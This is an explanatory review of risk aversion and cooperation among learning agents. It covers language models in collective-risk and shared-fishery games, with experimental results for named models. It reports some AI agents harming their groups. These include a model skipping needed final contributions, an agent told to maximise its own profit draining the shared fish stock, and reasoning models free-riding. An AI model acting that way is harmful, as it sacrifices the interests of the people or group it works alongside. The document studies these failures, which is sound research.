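In the first example, the worst 5% of outcomes from defecting are the 1% that lose 100 and another 4% that yield 5, for an average of −16. In the stag hunt, the worst 5% of outcomes from cooperating are the 3% in which the partner lets the player down and another 2% that yield 4, for an average of 1.6. Risk aversion thus leads a player who would otherwise defect to cooperate in the first example, because defecting is the riskier choice. In the stag hunt, trusting the partner is riskier, so risk aversion leads a player who would otherwise cooperate to defect.

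Whether a learner cooperates also depends on how risk-averse it is. With these payoffs, a learner that averages its worst 20% of outcomes cooperates in both examples, as does any learner that averages between about the worst 12% and the worst 52%. Su and colleagues recommend the entropic measure partly because it closely approximates conditional value at risk, but the two measures differ widely here (−76 and −16) because a rare, very large loss makes the entropic measure much more cautious.

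*Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference* (2026) offers some evidence of a protective effect from evolutionary theory. It models players who are uncertain whether punishment will follow and who differ in their attitude to that risk. Adding the uncertainty and the risk preferences can promote cooperation, even where it would otherwise fail to evolve.

### The price of paranoia

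Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, study the harmful side. In their stag hunt, two cooperators get 5 each, a player who cooperates alone loses 5, and a defector gets 2 whatever the partner does. A learner that maximises its average should cooperate if the partner does so with a probability of at least:

*p*\* = (2 − (−5)) / (5 − (−5)) = 0.7

They then make the learner risk-averse by subtracting β standard deviations from the average return of each action. This approximates entropic value at risk (EVaR) by treating returns as if they were normally distributed. The return from defecting doesn't vary, so its value stays at 2, while the value of cooperating falls. They prove that the threshold rises for every positive β and call this the EVaR paradox.

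The direction is right, but the printed formula makes the effect far too small. If the partner cooperates with probability *q*, and Δ is the spread between the best and worst payoffs from cooperating (10 here), the average payoff from cooperating exceeds that from defecting by Δ(*q* − *p*\*). The standard deviation is Δ√(*q*(1 − *q*)). At the new threshold the two choices are equally good:

Δ(*q* − *p*\*) = βΔ√(*q*(1 − *q*))

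Δ appears on both sides and cancels, leaving:

*q* = *p*\* + β√(*q*(1 − *q*))

The printed version instead adds β√(*p*\*(1 − *p*\*))/Δ to the old threshold. With β at 0.5, this raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.72, whereas solving the condition above gives 0.87. With β at 1, the printed version gives 0.75 and the condition gives 0.94. The extra division by Δ can't be right, because counting the payoffs in cents instead of dollars would then change how much trust the players need.

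The paradox doesn't depend on the bell-curve approximation either. For a learner that maximises the average of its worst share α of outcomes, the exact threshold for cooperating in a stag hunt is 1 − α(1 − *p*\*). When α is 5%, the threshold in this game is 0.985, so the learner cooperates only if its partner defects at most 1.5% of the time.

Ganguly and colleagues also argue that learners which maximise the average lose cooperation "irreversibly" once it falls below the threshold. This is a property of the learning rule: their games have a single state, so the pair is stuck and not ruined. (The equation they give for the collapse shows the cooperation rate sinking towards the threshold but never crossing it.)

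Their remedy is to leave the rewards alone and make the learner react less strongly when its partner is hard to predict. The learner keeps a running estimate *p̂* of how often the partner cooperates. Whenever the learner itself cooperates, it multiplies the resulting update by a "trust factor":

τ = 1 / (1 + β*p̂*(1 − *p̂*))

The factor is 1 for a completely predictable partner. When β is 1, it falls to 0.8 for a partner who cooperates half the time, so the learner gives the outcome a fifth less weight.

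Ganguly and colleagues' claim that damping always lowers the threshold doesn't follow from their own condition. The learner compares each reward with its recent average, and damping shrinks both good and bad surprises. If the learner has recently averaged 4, disappointments count for less, and its threshold falls from 0.70 to about 0.66. If it has averaged 0, good experiences count for less, and the threshold rises to about 0.74. Damping may help a pair keep cooperation that is already going well, which is its stated purpose, but it would make cooperation harder to restore. Two of the three lowered thresholds in their table are also lower than their formula gives. For the stag hunt, they list 0.58 instead of 0.68.

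In the main experiment, each learner trained for 3,000 episodes against an opponent that drew a new random strategy at every step. The learner with β at 1 settled into stable cooperation. A standard algorithm without damping cooperated about 63% of the time, and a learner with β at −1, which exaggerates its updates after cooperating, ended up defecting. When the researchers added more noise to the opponent's strategy, the learner with β at 1 cooperated more than 92% of the time, the standard algorithm about 75%, and the learner with β at −1 about 10%.

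A second experiment gave the opposite result. Over 200 episodes, learners with β at 1 or 2 fell to about 50% cooperation when the partner's behaviour was 40% noise, while those with β at 0 or −1 stayed above 90%. The labels also change, with β at 1 called "risk-seeking" in the first experiment and "risk-averse" in the second. The two sets of results therefore can't both support the remedy as described. The mathematical argument is better evidence for the paradox than either of them.

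An opponent that picks a random strategy at every step is also an odd choice for testing cooperation, because it neither learns nor responds. In the one-strike game, it would probably end the game within a few rounds, no matter how patiently the learner played.

If caution prevents agents from trusting each other, optimism might help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the adversary with a helper that shifts probabilities towards good outcomes. In their small gridworld, two agents do best by meeting at one location but receive a penalty of 10 if either strays from it. A second location gives a smaller reward but is safer. Learners that maximised the average mostly settled at the safer location, while optimistic learners found the better one. On a task in which two agents balance a ball together, optimistic learners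 averaged 169.2 over ten runs, slightly above the 167.1 of ordinary learners. The agents in these tests share all rewards, so neither can gain by defecting. They can also try again after a penalty of 10, whereas an optimistic agent in the one-strike game could not recover from trusting a partner that defects.

### When free-riding is the gamble

Risk aversion favors cooperation when a player who defects is relying on the partner to cooperate. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*. Both players receive 1 if at least one of them does a job, and anyone who does it loses 0.4. If the partner does the job 90% of the time, free-riding yields 0.9 on average, while doing the job always yields 0.6. But the worst 5% of outcomes for a free-rider are all 0, so a sufficiently cautious player does the job itself.

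Qu and colleagues train each agent against an adversary that imitates its partner and is penalised for departing from the partner's behaviour. They prove that enough risk aversion of this kind rules out equilibria in which one player does much more of the work than the other. In a cooking game with a penalty of 0.2 for each step moved, ordinary learners ended up with one agent working and the other standing by in all 30 training runs, whereas both agents worked when trained with the risk-averse method. The method also raised the accuracy of pairs of small language models solving mathematics problems by debate, by up to 13.8 percentage points.

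Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, use the same kind of imagined adversary to make learning converge. In their actor-critic algorithm, one part of the agent (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. They prove that the algorithm approaches a single equilibrium in games with many states if the agents are risk-averse enough and their choices are random enough. The required levels of risk aversion and randomness don't depend on the game's payoffs. This is a strong result because learners in such games can otherwise cycle or settle on different behavior from run to run.

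But the proof does not apply to games where ruin is possible, because it assumes that play can always get from any state to any other, whatever the agents do. Ruin is an absorbing state, which play cannot leave. The proof also requires the agents to keep trying every action while they gather data, which would soon lead to ruin in the one-strike game. Even where the theorem holds, the single equilibrium need not be cooperative.

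Zhang and Mazumdar nevertheless tested the method in a game with a partly irreversible defection. Two agents start in one corner of a five-by-five grid. The opposite corner is a cooperation zone, and each of the other two corners is one agent's defection zone. An agent that enters its own defection zone must stay there until the episode ends, at step 50. An agent in the cooperation zone is held there with probability 0.7 at each step. Once both agents have reached a zone, they receive these rewards per step:

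| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0.5 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Under the lock-in, the cooperator gets 0.5 a step instead of 2, while the defector gets 3 instead of 2. The cooperator can't persuade the defector to cooperate again. It could retaliate by leaving, which would cut the defector's reward to 0 for the rest of the episode, but it would lose its own 0.5 as well. The lock-in is therefore closer to a commitment than to ruin, because once one agent defects, the other gets more by cooperating than by leaving. There are two equilibria, each with one defector and one cooperator, and agents that maximise their average reward can be drawn to either.

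Across ten runs of 20,000 episodes, agents without risk aversion learned inconsistently, and some runs may never have settled. Risk-averse agents learned faster, and their results were similar across runs. Zhang and Mazumdar explain that a risk-averse agent expects that if it defects, the other agent will not cooperate, leaving it stuck in a zone with no reward. Both agents therefore choose to cooperate and get more reward together.

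If the game is treated as a single choice between zones, defecting has the higher average payoff when the other agent cooperates more than a third of the time. An agent that maximizes the average of its worst 5% of outcomes would defect only if it were about 97% sure the other would cooperate. Cooperating is the safer choice in this game because it still yields 0.5 when the other agent defects. If the other agent defects in the one-strike game, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1.

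### When any defection can ruin everyone

In the one-strike game, defecting ends the game for certain, while cooperating exposes the player to the partner's defection. Risk aversion could therefore favor either choice, depending on what the player believes about the partner and how likely a defection is to be fatal.

Suppose that any round containing a defection is fatal with a given probability, and that players who survive the present round will cooperate for ever after. The discount factor is 0.9 and stands only for impatience. A learner then needs to believe that the partner will cooperate in this round with at least the following probability before it will cooperate itself:

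| Chance that a defection is fatal | Learner that maximises its average | Learner that maximises the average of its worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Defects whatever it believes | 4% |
| 50% | 8% | 90% |
| 100% | 4% | 95% |

In the top row, the worst outcomes occur when the game ends. Defecting always risks ending it, and cooperating avoids that risk if the partner also cooperates, so the learner needs only a little trust in its partner to cooperate. In the bottom row, the worst outcomes occur when the partner defects. Fear of that defection, which already makes this game a stag hunt, then dominates the decision, and the learner gives up a likely 30 points to secure one.

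Making ruin worse lowers the trust needed by a learner that maximises its average payoff, but hardly affects the risk-averse learner. If ruined players lost 10 a round forever, the risk-averse learner would still need 95% trust in the bottom row.

A partner that is still exploring at random cooperates about half the time. If the learner expects this, risk aversion reverses its choice in all three rows. It makes the learner cooperate when a defection is fatal one time in 20, but defect when a defection is fatal half the time or always.

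## Language models when one missed contribution can sink the group

A reinforcement learner has to experience the group's ruin to learn about it, but a language model can read in its prompt that a missed contribution could cause it, and so could in principle avoid that mistake from its first move. A study from October 2026 tested how language models respond to such a warning in the collective-risk dilemma.

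Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, then sees what the others put in. Nobody gets a contribution back. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep their remaining units. If it holds less, they all lose those units with probability *p*, decided by a single draw for the whole group.

### Why equal shares leave no margin

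If the six players split the target equally, each contributes 2 a round, or 20 in all, and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise gets nothing, for an average of 40(1 − *p*). Players who care only about their average payoff therefore do best as a group by contributing nothing when *p* is below 50%, and just enough to reach the target when it is above 50%. At 50%, the two plans are equally good.

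High risk doesn't guarantee that the group will reach the target. One player can contribute at most 40, which is too little to reach it alone, so contributing is pointless if the other five give nothing. Everyone giving nothing is therefore an equilibrium at every level of risk, much as mutual defection always is in the one-strike game. When *p* is below 1, every equilibrium that reaches the target totals exactly 120, because if the total were higher, a contributor could give less and keep the difference. No player in these equilibria contributes more than 40*p*, because anyone giving more would do better to give nothing and risk losing the full 40.

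When a group contributes only just enough to reach its target, one missed contribution in the last round can make it fail. Early in the game it would take many, because players can make up for them later. If a player skips a payment of 2 in the third round, that player or another can pay 4 in a later round. But after nine rounds of equal shares the pool holds 108, and it needs 2 more from every player. If one of them pays nothing and the rest pay 2, the pool ends at 118, 2 short of the target, and there are no rounds left to make up the difference.

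Skipping that last payment lowers the player's own expected payoff unless the risk of losing everything, *p*, is small. Paying leaves the player with a certain 20 units. Skipping leaves 22, which the player keeps with probability 1 − *p*, so skipping is better only if *p* is below one in eleven, or about 9%. At 90% risk, skipping cuts the player's expected payoff from 20 to 2.2. In the one-strike game, ruin destroys future income, so a player loses nothing from it in the last round. Here it destroys savings, so a player who expects the other five to pay does better by paying too whenever the risk is above that 9% threshold.

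### How people and evolving populations do

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008. They gave each player 40 euros and promised to spend the pool of a successful group on a newspaper advertisement about climate change, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reports a later repeat of the experiment. Groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk of losing their remaining money was 90%, and in none when it was 10%. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) points out that most groups missed by a small margin. This is the worst way to fail, because the players contribute nearly as much as success requires and still risk losing the rest of their money.

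Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, modelled a simpler version in a large population whose members copy whoever does better. Each player contributes either a fixed share of their endowment or nothing, and a group is safe if it has enough contributors. Without risk, contributors always earn less than defectors and die out. With risk, contributing can earn a player more than defecting, but only if their group would be one contributor short without them.

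In the main example, a group of six needs three contributors, who each give a tenth of their endowment. If a fraction *x* of the population contributes, the chance that exactly two of a player's five partners contribute is 10*x*²(1 − *x*)³. Contributing pays when that chance, multiplied by the risk, exceeds 0.1. At 100% risk, contributing spreads once about 12% of the population does it, and levels off at about 74%. At 50% risk, the two figures are 20% and 63%. Below about 29% risk, contributors die out from any starting point.

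High risk thus turns a game that defection always wins into a coordination problem, in which the result depends on how many players contribute at the start. In a small population, random errors can push the number of contributors past the point where contributing starts to spread. When the risk was high, contributors were in the majority most of the time in Santos and Pacheco's population of 50. Ten rounds are too few for a single group with one pool to rely on such errors.

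### Five models and eleven levels of risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games with five models: Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google, GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, Qwen3-235B from Alibaba and Grok 4.20 from xAI. They chose models a firm might plausibly run in large numbers, and none is its maker's strongest. Qwen and Grok ran without a reasoning mode. Each condition had ten games, enough to reveal large differences but not small ones.

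Every decision came from a separate call to the model, with no memory of earlier calls. The prompt included the rules, the risk and all past contributions, but the model had to add up the pool itself. The standard wording described the pool as a "climate account", included the statement that the group "must" reach the target, and hinted twice at an equal split, but didn't specify what the player should aim for.

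In the first experiment, six copies of one model played together at risks of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The average contributions, out of 40, and the results over all eleven levels were:

| Model | Contribution at 0% risk | At 10% | At 90% | Games reaching the target | Share of the best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
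| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |

All the models except Grok contributed about the same amount at every positive level of risk. Human groups failed to reach the target at 10% risk and often reached it at 90%. Claude and Gemini reached it at both, although it isn't worth reaching at 10%.

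A success rate alone is a poor measure of how well a group played. Gemini and Grok both reached the target every time, but Gemini's players almost always paid exactly 2 units a round, while Grok's reached the target by about the seventh round and then paid another 13 units each with no further benefit.

Qwen failed in almost the opposite way. It contributed 2 units in 99% of its decisions over the first nine rounds, then nothing in 95% of its decisions in the tenth. Only 2 of its 110 games reached the target, but all 110 would have if every player had repeated its ninth move. At 90% risk, Qwen's players could expect about 2 units each, compared with 20 if they had reached the target and 4 if nobody had contributed at all.

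People also contribute less as a public goods game nears its end, but the round number, rather than temptation, seems to have triggered Qwen's habit of skipping the last payment. Across all games with the standard prompt, it skipped that payment 93% of the time both when the group needed it and when the other players' usual payments would have been enough.

GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, adjusted its payments to the pool, which made its groups much more likely to fail when they had a little to spare. It skipped its last payment only 2% of the time when that payment was essential, but 53% of the time when the others' usual payments would be enough without it. Skipping in the second case is sensible for one player, but six copies can all skip for the same reason. Among Luna's own groups, those exactly on schedule after nine rounds reached the target in 92% of 99 games, while those ahead of schedule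 reached it in only 27% of 26 games.

Across all five models, groups missed the target in 121 self-play games with a positive risk. In every one, the group had been on or ahead of schedule through the ninth round, so its contributions up to that point gave no sign that it would fail.

### What the wording changed

The standard prompt might have produced these results, so Huynh and colleagues first removed its two hints about an equal split. Claude, Gemini and Luna contributed about as much as before, and nearly all of Gemini's players still contributed exactly 2 a round, an amount they could work out from the target. Qwen's contributions rose from about 18 to 35. Its groups then reached the target every time but earned only half as much as before, because they contributed far more than the target required.

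Rewording the prompt in two ways that kept every rule, or setting the sampling temperature (which controls randomness) to zero, changed the average contributions of the four models other than Grok by at most one unit. The failures varied more. Under one rewording, Grok contributed about 21 units instead of 35. Across all the prompts, the share of Qwen's players that skipped the last contribution ranged from 41% to 100%, so testing Qwen with a single prompt could badly mislead someone about how dangerous it is as a partner.

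Next, the researchers replaced the loaded phrases with neutral ones, such as changing "climate account" to "shared account". This made little difference at zero risk. Claude still contributed 18 units, Gemini and Qwen contributed about their usual amounts, and Grok contributed nearly everything. Concern for the climate therefore probably doesn't explain those contributions.

Stating a goal had a much larger effect. To the neutral prompt the researchers added an opening that described a paid experiment in which "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The average contributions became:

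| Model | 0% risk | 10% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing when there was nothing to protect, but still contributed a full share at 10% risk. Only Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to a full share at high risk, which roughly matches the break-even calculation. But none of its ten groups at 10% risk reached the target, so the 7.7 units contributed were wasted. Qwen contributed less at every risk level and never reached the target.

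The researchers tested only one goal prompt, which was selfish, and none that told the model to maximise the group's payoff. The drop at zero risk could therefore come from having any clear goal or from the push towards self-interest.

### Correct answers and unchanged play

In another 150 games, the researchers questioned one of the six players in the first, fifth and tenth rounds. They used separate calls, so the answers never entered the game. All five models answered every question about the rules correctly, but the prompt contained those answers.

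One question required the models to calculate whether contributing 2 every round in a group that reaches the target gives more cash on average than contributing nothing in a group that misses it. The right answer changes at 50% risk. Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and Luna 84%. In the first and fifth rounds at 10% risk, these three models answered 97% of the time that contributing nothing gives more cash. Yet the players who gave those answers contributed 20.1 units on average over the game, compared with 20.3 at 90% risk.

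Qwen answered all 90 times that contributing nothing was better, whatever the risk. This was right when the risk was 10% and wrong when it was 50% or 90%, but the Qwen player being questioned contributed 18 units at each risk level. Grok answered correctly 46% of the time.

This gap supports only limited conclusions, because the question supplied the group's result under each plan, whereas a player has to guess what the others will do. A cautious player could also agree that contributing nothing pays more on average and still prefer the certain 20. But the answers show that Claude and Gemini could compare the averages, so an inability to do so doesn't explain why they contributed at 10% risk.

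### When contributing cannot help

Equal contributions at 10% and 90% risk are weak evidence of a fixed habit, because a cautious player could also make them. Economists often describe attitudes to risk by valuing *w* units of money at *w*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a higher γ means more caution. At 10% risk, a player prefers a certain 20 to a 90% chance of 40 if γ is at least 0.85. Once γ reaches 1, the logarithmic utility used in many textbooks, the player won't accept any chance of ending with nothing. A player that judged plans by the average of their worst 5% of outcomes would also pay its share whenever the risk exceeded 2.5%, if it expected the group to succeed.

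Two situations distinguish caution from habit. In one, the risk is zero, so contributing only reduces the player's own savings. A cautious player has no reason to give up 20 units to avoid a loss that can't happen, and neither does a generous one, because no other player receives the money. Yet with the standard prompt, every player of every model except Luna contributed something. Arithmetic errors probably don't explain this, because recognizing that a 0% risk is harmless requires no arithmetic.

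Contributing is also pointless once the pool has reached the target or can no longer reach it, if *p* is below 1. To test this, Huynh and colleagues seated one model with five scripted partners, without telling it that they were scripted. In some games the partners never contributed, so the group was bound to fail. In others they always paid 4, so it was bound to succeed. In most of these games the outcome was certain after the sixth round. The models contributed these amounts per game before and after that point:

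| Model | Before, partners pay 0 | Before, partners pay 4 | After, partners pay 0 | After, partners pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Early payments are excusable because a player has to learn how its partners behave, but later payments are wasted whatever the player believes about its partners. Arithmetic errors could explain some of the later payments, since the prompt never showed the total. However, Claude, Gemini and Luna had the same information and nearly always stopped paying in time.

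The five models seem to need different explanations. Claude and Gemini identified when the outcome was certain, and adding one sentence about cash to the prompt nearly eliminated their contributions when there was no risk. They may have treated reaching the target as their task until that sentence gave them another goal. With that goal, their play is consistent with either strong caution or a rule of contributing an equal share whenever there is any risk.

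Caution alone probably doesn't explain Luna's contributions. With the standard prompt, Luna contributed nothing at zero risk and a full share at every other level, as a cautious player would. But when told that only its own cash mattered, Luna cut its contribution at 10% risk from 20 to 7.7. A player that had contributed only to protect its own cash should have kept contributing the full share.

An equal share is an obvious amount to contribute, as Huynh and colleagues suggest, and it accounts well for Gemini's 2 a round. It doesn't account for Grok, which opened with 4 in about half of the scripted games and mostly repeated whatever it had opened with, regardless of its partners. A fixed habit is the best description available for Grok's play and for Qwen's skipped contribution in the last round, though it doesn't explain where the habit came from.

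The researchers also fitted a small decision tree to predict each model's next move from its own last move, the state of the pool and other facts about the game. Removing the level of risk from these inputs did not make the tree less accurate for any model.

Other scripted partners always contributed 2 units per round, so the group reached its target only if the model contributed enough. The best response was to contribute nothing when the risk was below 50% and 20 units in total when it was above. No model's average contribution differed by more than 2 units between low and high risk. In 47 of 50 games, Qwen contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so the group missed the target by 2 units. In the same position, Gemini's group reached the target in all 50 games.

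The models played perfectly in 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in each of those 186 the perfect total was 20. They found the best reply only when it matched what they usually did.

### One different player at the table

To see how models with different habits play together, the researchers mixed every pair of models in groups of six for another 1,500 games, at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. The pool in these groups often stood at exactly 108 before the last round, one round of equal shares short of the target. In that position, Qwen contributed nothing in 92% of its decisions, compared with 9% for Claude, 1.4% for Luna, 0.1% for Gemini and 0% for Grok.

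How much damage this did depended on how much the other players had overpaid:

| Model | Success with six copies | Success with five copies and one Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 30 of 30 games |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 11 of 30 games |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 9 of 30 games |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 30 of 30 games |

Gemini had the best record in self-play, with no failures and almost no waste, but it was among the most fragile when a different model joined the group, because its groups still needed every member's contribution in the last round. Claude's players contributed about 21 units each when 20 were needed, and this 5% excess covered Qwen's missing contribution every time. Grok's groups had a far larger reserve, but they contributed nearly everything they owned to build it.

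A generous player can sometimes rescue a group of unreliable ones. With one Grok player among five Qwens, the group reached the target in 25 of 30 games. With one Claude instead of Grok, it did so in 7. Generous players can also lead others to contribute less. Beside five Grok players, Luna contributed only 10.5 units, Gemini 14.6 and Claude 16.1. Claude and Gemini contributed less mostly because they stopped when the pool was full, but Luna contributed less from the start.

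Of the 385 mixed groups that missed the target, 323 contained Qwen. If every Qwen player that paid nothing in the last round had paid 2, and all other moves had stayed the same, 298 of those 323 groups would have succeeded. This result is a calculation, and the researchers didn't test it by making Qwen pay and rerunning the games.

More capable models might avoid Qwen's mistake, but better reasoning could bring other problems. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models became free-riders in a public goods game, where players share the benefit of all contributions equally, regardless of how much each contributed. In the collective-risk dilemma, better reasoning should lead a model to make a needed last payment when the risk is 10% or more, but also to pay nothing when the risk is low or the other players seem certain to fail.

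### Which model spreads

Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs from these games to simulate a population in which agents copy whichever model earns more, under the same copying rule as in Hilbe and colleagues' work, with β at 1. Occasionally an agent switches to a new model, which either takes over the population or disappears before the next one arrives. The leading models, with the share of time that each one held the population, were:

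| Risk | Population of six | Population of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Qwen, 89% | Qwen, almost 100% |
| 50% | Qwen, 66% | Gemini, almost 100% |
| 90% | Qwen, 47% | Gemini, almost 100% |

Qwen does well in the population of six because all six agents play in the same game. They face the same pool and the same lottery, so below 100% risk an agent that contributes less has a higher expected payoff than the others, even if the group fails. At 90% risk, a single Qwen among five Geminis earned 9.5 units on average and the Geminis 9.2. All six would have had 20 if Qwen had contributed its share. But an agent that compares its payoff only with those of the others in the game sees Qwen slightly ahead, and may copy it.

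A larger population contains groups that Qwen hasn't damaged. If one agent in 30 is Qwen and the rest are Gemini, a Gemini agent has a 5 in 29 chance of being in Qwen's group. Its average payoff is then about 18.1, well above Qwen's 9.5, so the agents copy Gemini. The chance that one Qwen takes over a population of Geminis is 26% when there are six agents and practically zero when there are 30. Gemini becomes the overall winner once the population reaches seven agents at 90% risk, or eight at 50% risk.

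Copying whoever earned most in a single group can make the group less likely to reach its target. At 90% risk, a model chosen at random from the five reaches the target in 76% of its self-play games. The models that selection favours in the population of six reach it in 47%, or in 1% if the agents copy higher earners much more reliably. Increasing the group size, rather than the population size, may not help, since Willis and colleagues (2026) found that copying high earners drove larger groups towards selfish play in a similar game.

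Gemini's success also depends on which rivals are available and how strongly payoffs affect copying. When the copying rule is ten times less sensitive to payoffs, Luna narrowly leads in the population of six at 50% and 90% risk. If Qwen is left out, Luna also wins in that population at β = 1, at all three levels of risk. At 10% risk, the best strategy is to contribute nothing, for an expected payoff of 36 units. None of the five models does this, so selection favors Qwen, which contributes about 18 units and still misses the target.

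## Language models sharing a resource that can be emptied

A group that shares a commons avoids ruin by limiting what it takes, rather than by contributing enough, as in the collective-risk dilemma. Whatever the group leaves grows back. Most experiments that have language models share a commons build on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024).

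### Five fishers and a lake

Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. A run lasts 12 months. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, up to everything in the lake. The catches then become public and the agents talk. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and the agents can catch nothing for the rest of the run. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

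From a full lake the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. Suppose it takes 60 tons once and then goes back to 50. The next three months start with 80, 60 and 20 tons, so the lake is empty in the fourth month. Because the remaining fish double each month, the shortfall from a full lake doubles too. To repair one month's excess, the agents have to take less than 10 tons each for a while. At 80 tons, a total catch of 40 only holds the stock steady, while a catch of 30 refills the lake.

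The original survival rates are out of date, since all the models are more than two years old. GPT-4o lasted the full year in 53% of its runs across the three versions, Claude-3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. The other eight models in the main comparison never lasted the full year. Several of them, including Llama-3-70B and Claude-3 Haiku, used up the resource in the first month of every run.

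The agents make their first catch before they talk, so a group that badly misjudges it never discusses the mistake. That makes the first month the part of GovSim closest to the one-strike game. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses a version of the fishery that opens with a discussion-only round, though a collapse still ends the run and sets all later rewards to zero. Talking helped the groups that lasted long enough to do it. Piatti and colleagues found that communication reduced overuse by 21% and that 62% of the conversation was negotiation.

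### Greed or bad arithmetic

The replications suggest that many of the collapses came from a mistake about how much could safely be caught, rather than from greed. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishery three times per setting and added newer models. Five copies of GPT-4o-mini each took exactly 20 tons in the first month, dividing the whole lake equally when they could safely have divided only half of it.

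GovSim includes a prompt meant to encourage "universalization", or asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. It tells each agent that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 lasted 12 months instead of one, and Llama-3-8B lasted 12 instead of two. But the prompt supplies a number along with the moral idea, and *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al.) found that the number accounted for most of the improvement. It also found that explicit figures consistently worked better than abstract ethical prompts.

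This fits the original study's diagnosis that most models failed to work out the long-term effects of their catches. A model's ability to form beliefs about the other agents correlated strongly (0.83) with how long its groups survived. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) likewise treats overuse by groups of language models as a failure of coordination and foresight, and contrasts this with the classical account, in which each user rationally exploits the rest.

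The wording of the task mattered too. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house that becomes unlivable if too much rubbish piles up, but kept the mathematics the same. Of the eleven models they tested in both settings, three lasted the full period in the fishery and eight did so in the house. They attribute the difference to loss aversion, a stronger reaction to losses than to equal gains. Another reason may be that an agent that cleans too much still saves the house, while one that fishes too much empties the lake.

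Newer models generally did better. DeepSeek-V3 lasted 12 months in every run and caught 99.5% of what the researchers counted as the maximum sustainable harvest. GPT-4o survived too, but it was so cautious that it caught only 59%. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained for reasoning outperformed general-purpose models of similar size, and that newer models depended less on the prompt to spell out the limits. (In the public goods game of *Corrupted by Reasoning*, reasoning had the opposite effect.)

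### One fisher who takes too much

In the original study, four copies of GPT-4o had three months to establish a sustainable fishing pattern before they were joined by a fifth agent that had been told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average gain per agent fell from 66 units to 35. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to reduce its catch to a sustainable level.

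Curvo and colleagues mixed models without telling any of them to be selfish:

| Group of five | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival in months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | All | 12 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | None | 3.7 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | One in three | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.3 |

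GPT-4o-mini overfished in the first month, then cut back when its partners objected. Whether this saved the fish stock depended on how many copies had overfished and whether the others took less to compensate. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo never ran out of fish when each played only with its own copies, but including one GPT-4o-mini led every GPT-4-turbo group, and no DeepSeek-V3 group, to exhaust the stock.

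An agent determined to exploit the others is harder to stop. *Restitution Over Deterrence* reports that a single greedy outsider drove the fish stock to zero in two or three rounds despite social pressure. In GovSim's lake, an outsider who took two to five times its share would cause the same rapid collapse if the other four kept catching 10 tons each.

The remedy was a majority vote that immediately returned the offender's catch to the lake. It improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight runs from different random seeds. Expelling the outsider or returning the catch later worked less well. Two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider by talking to it.

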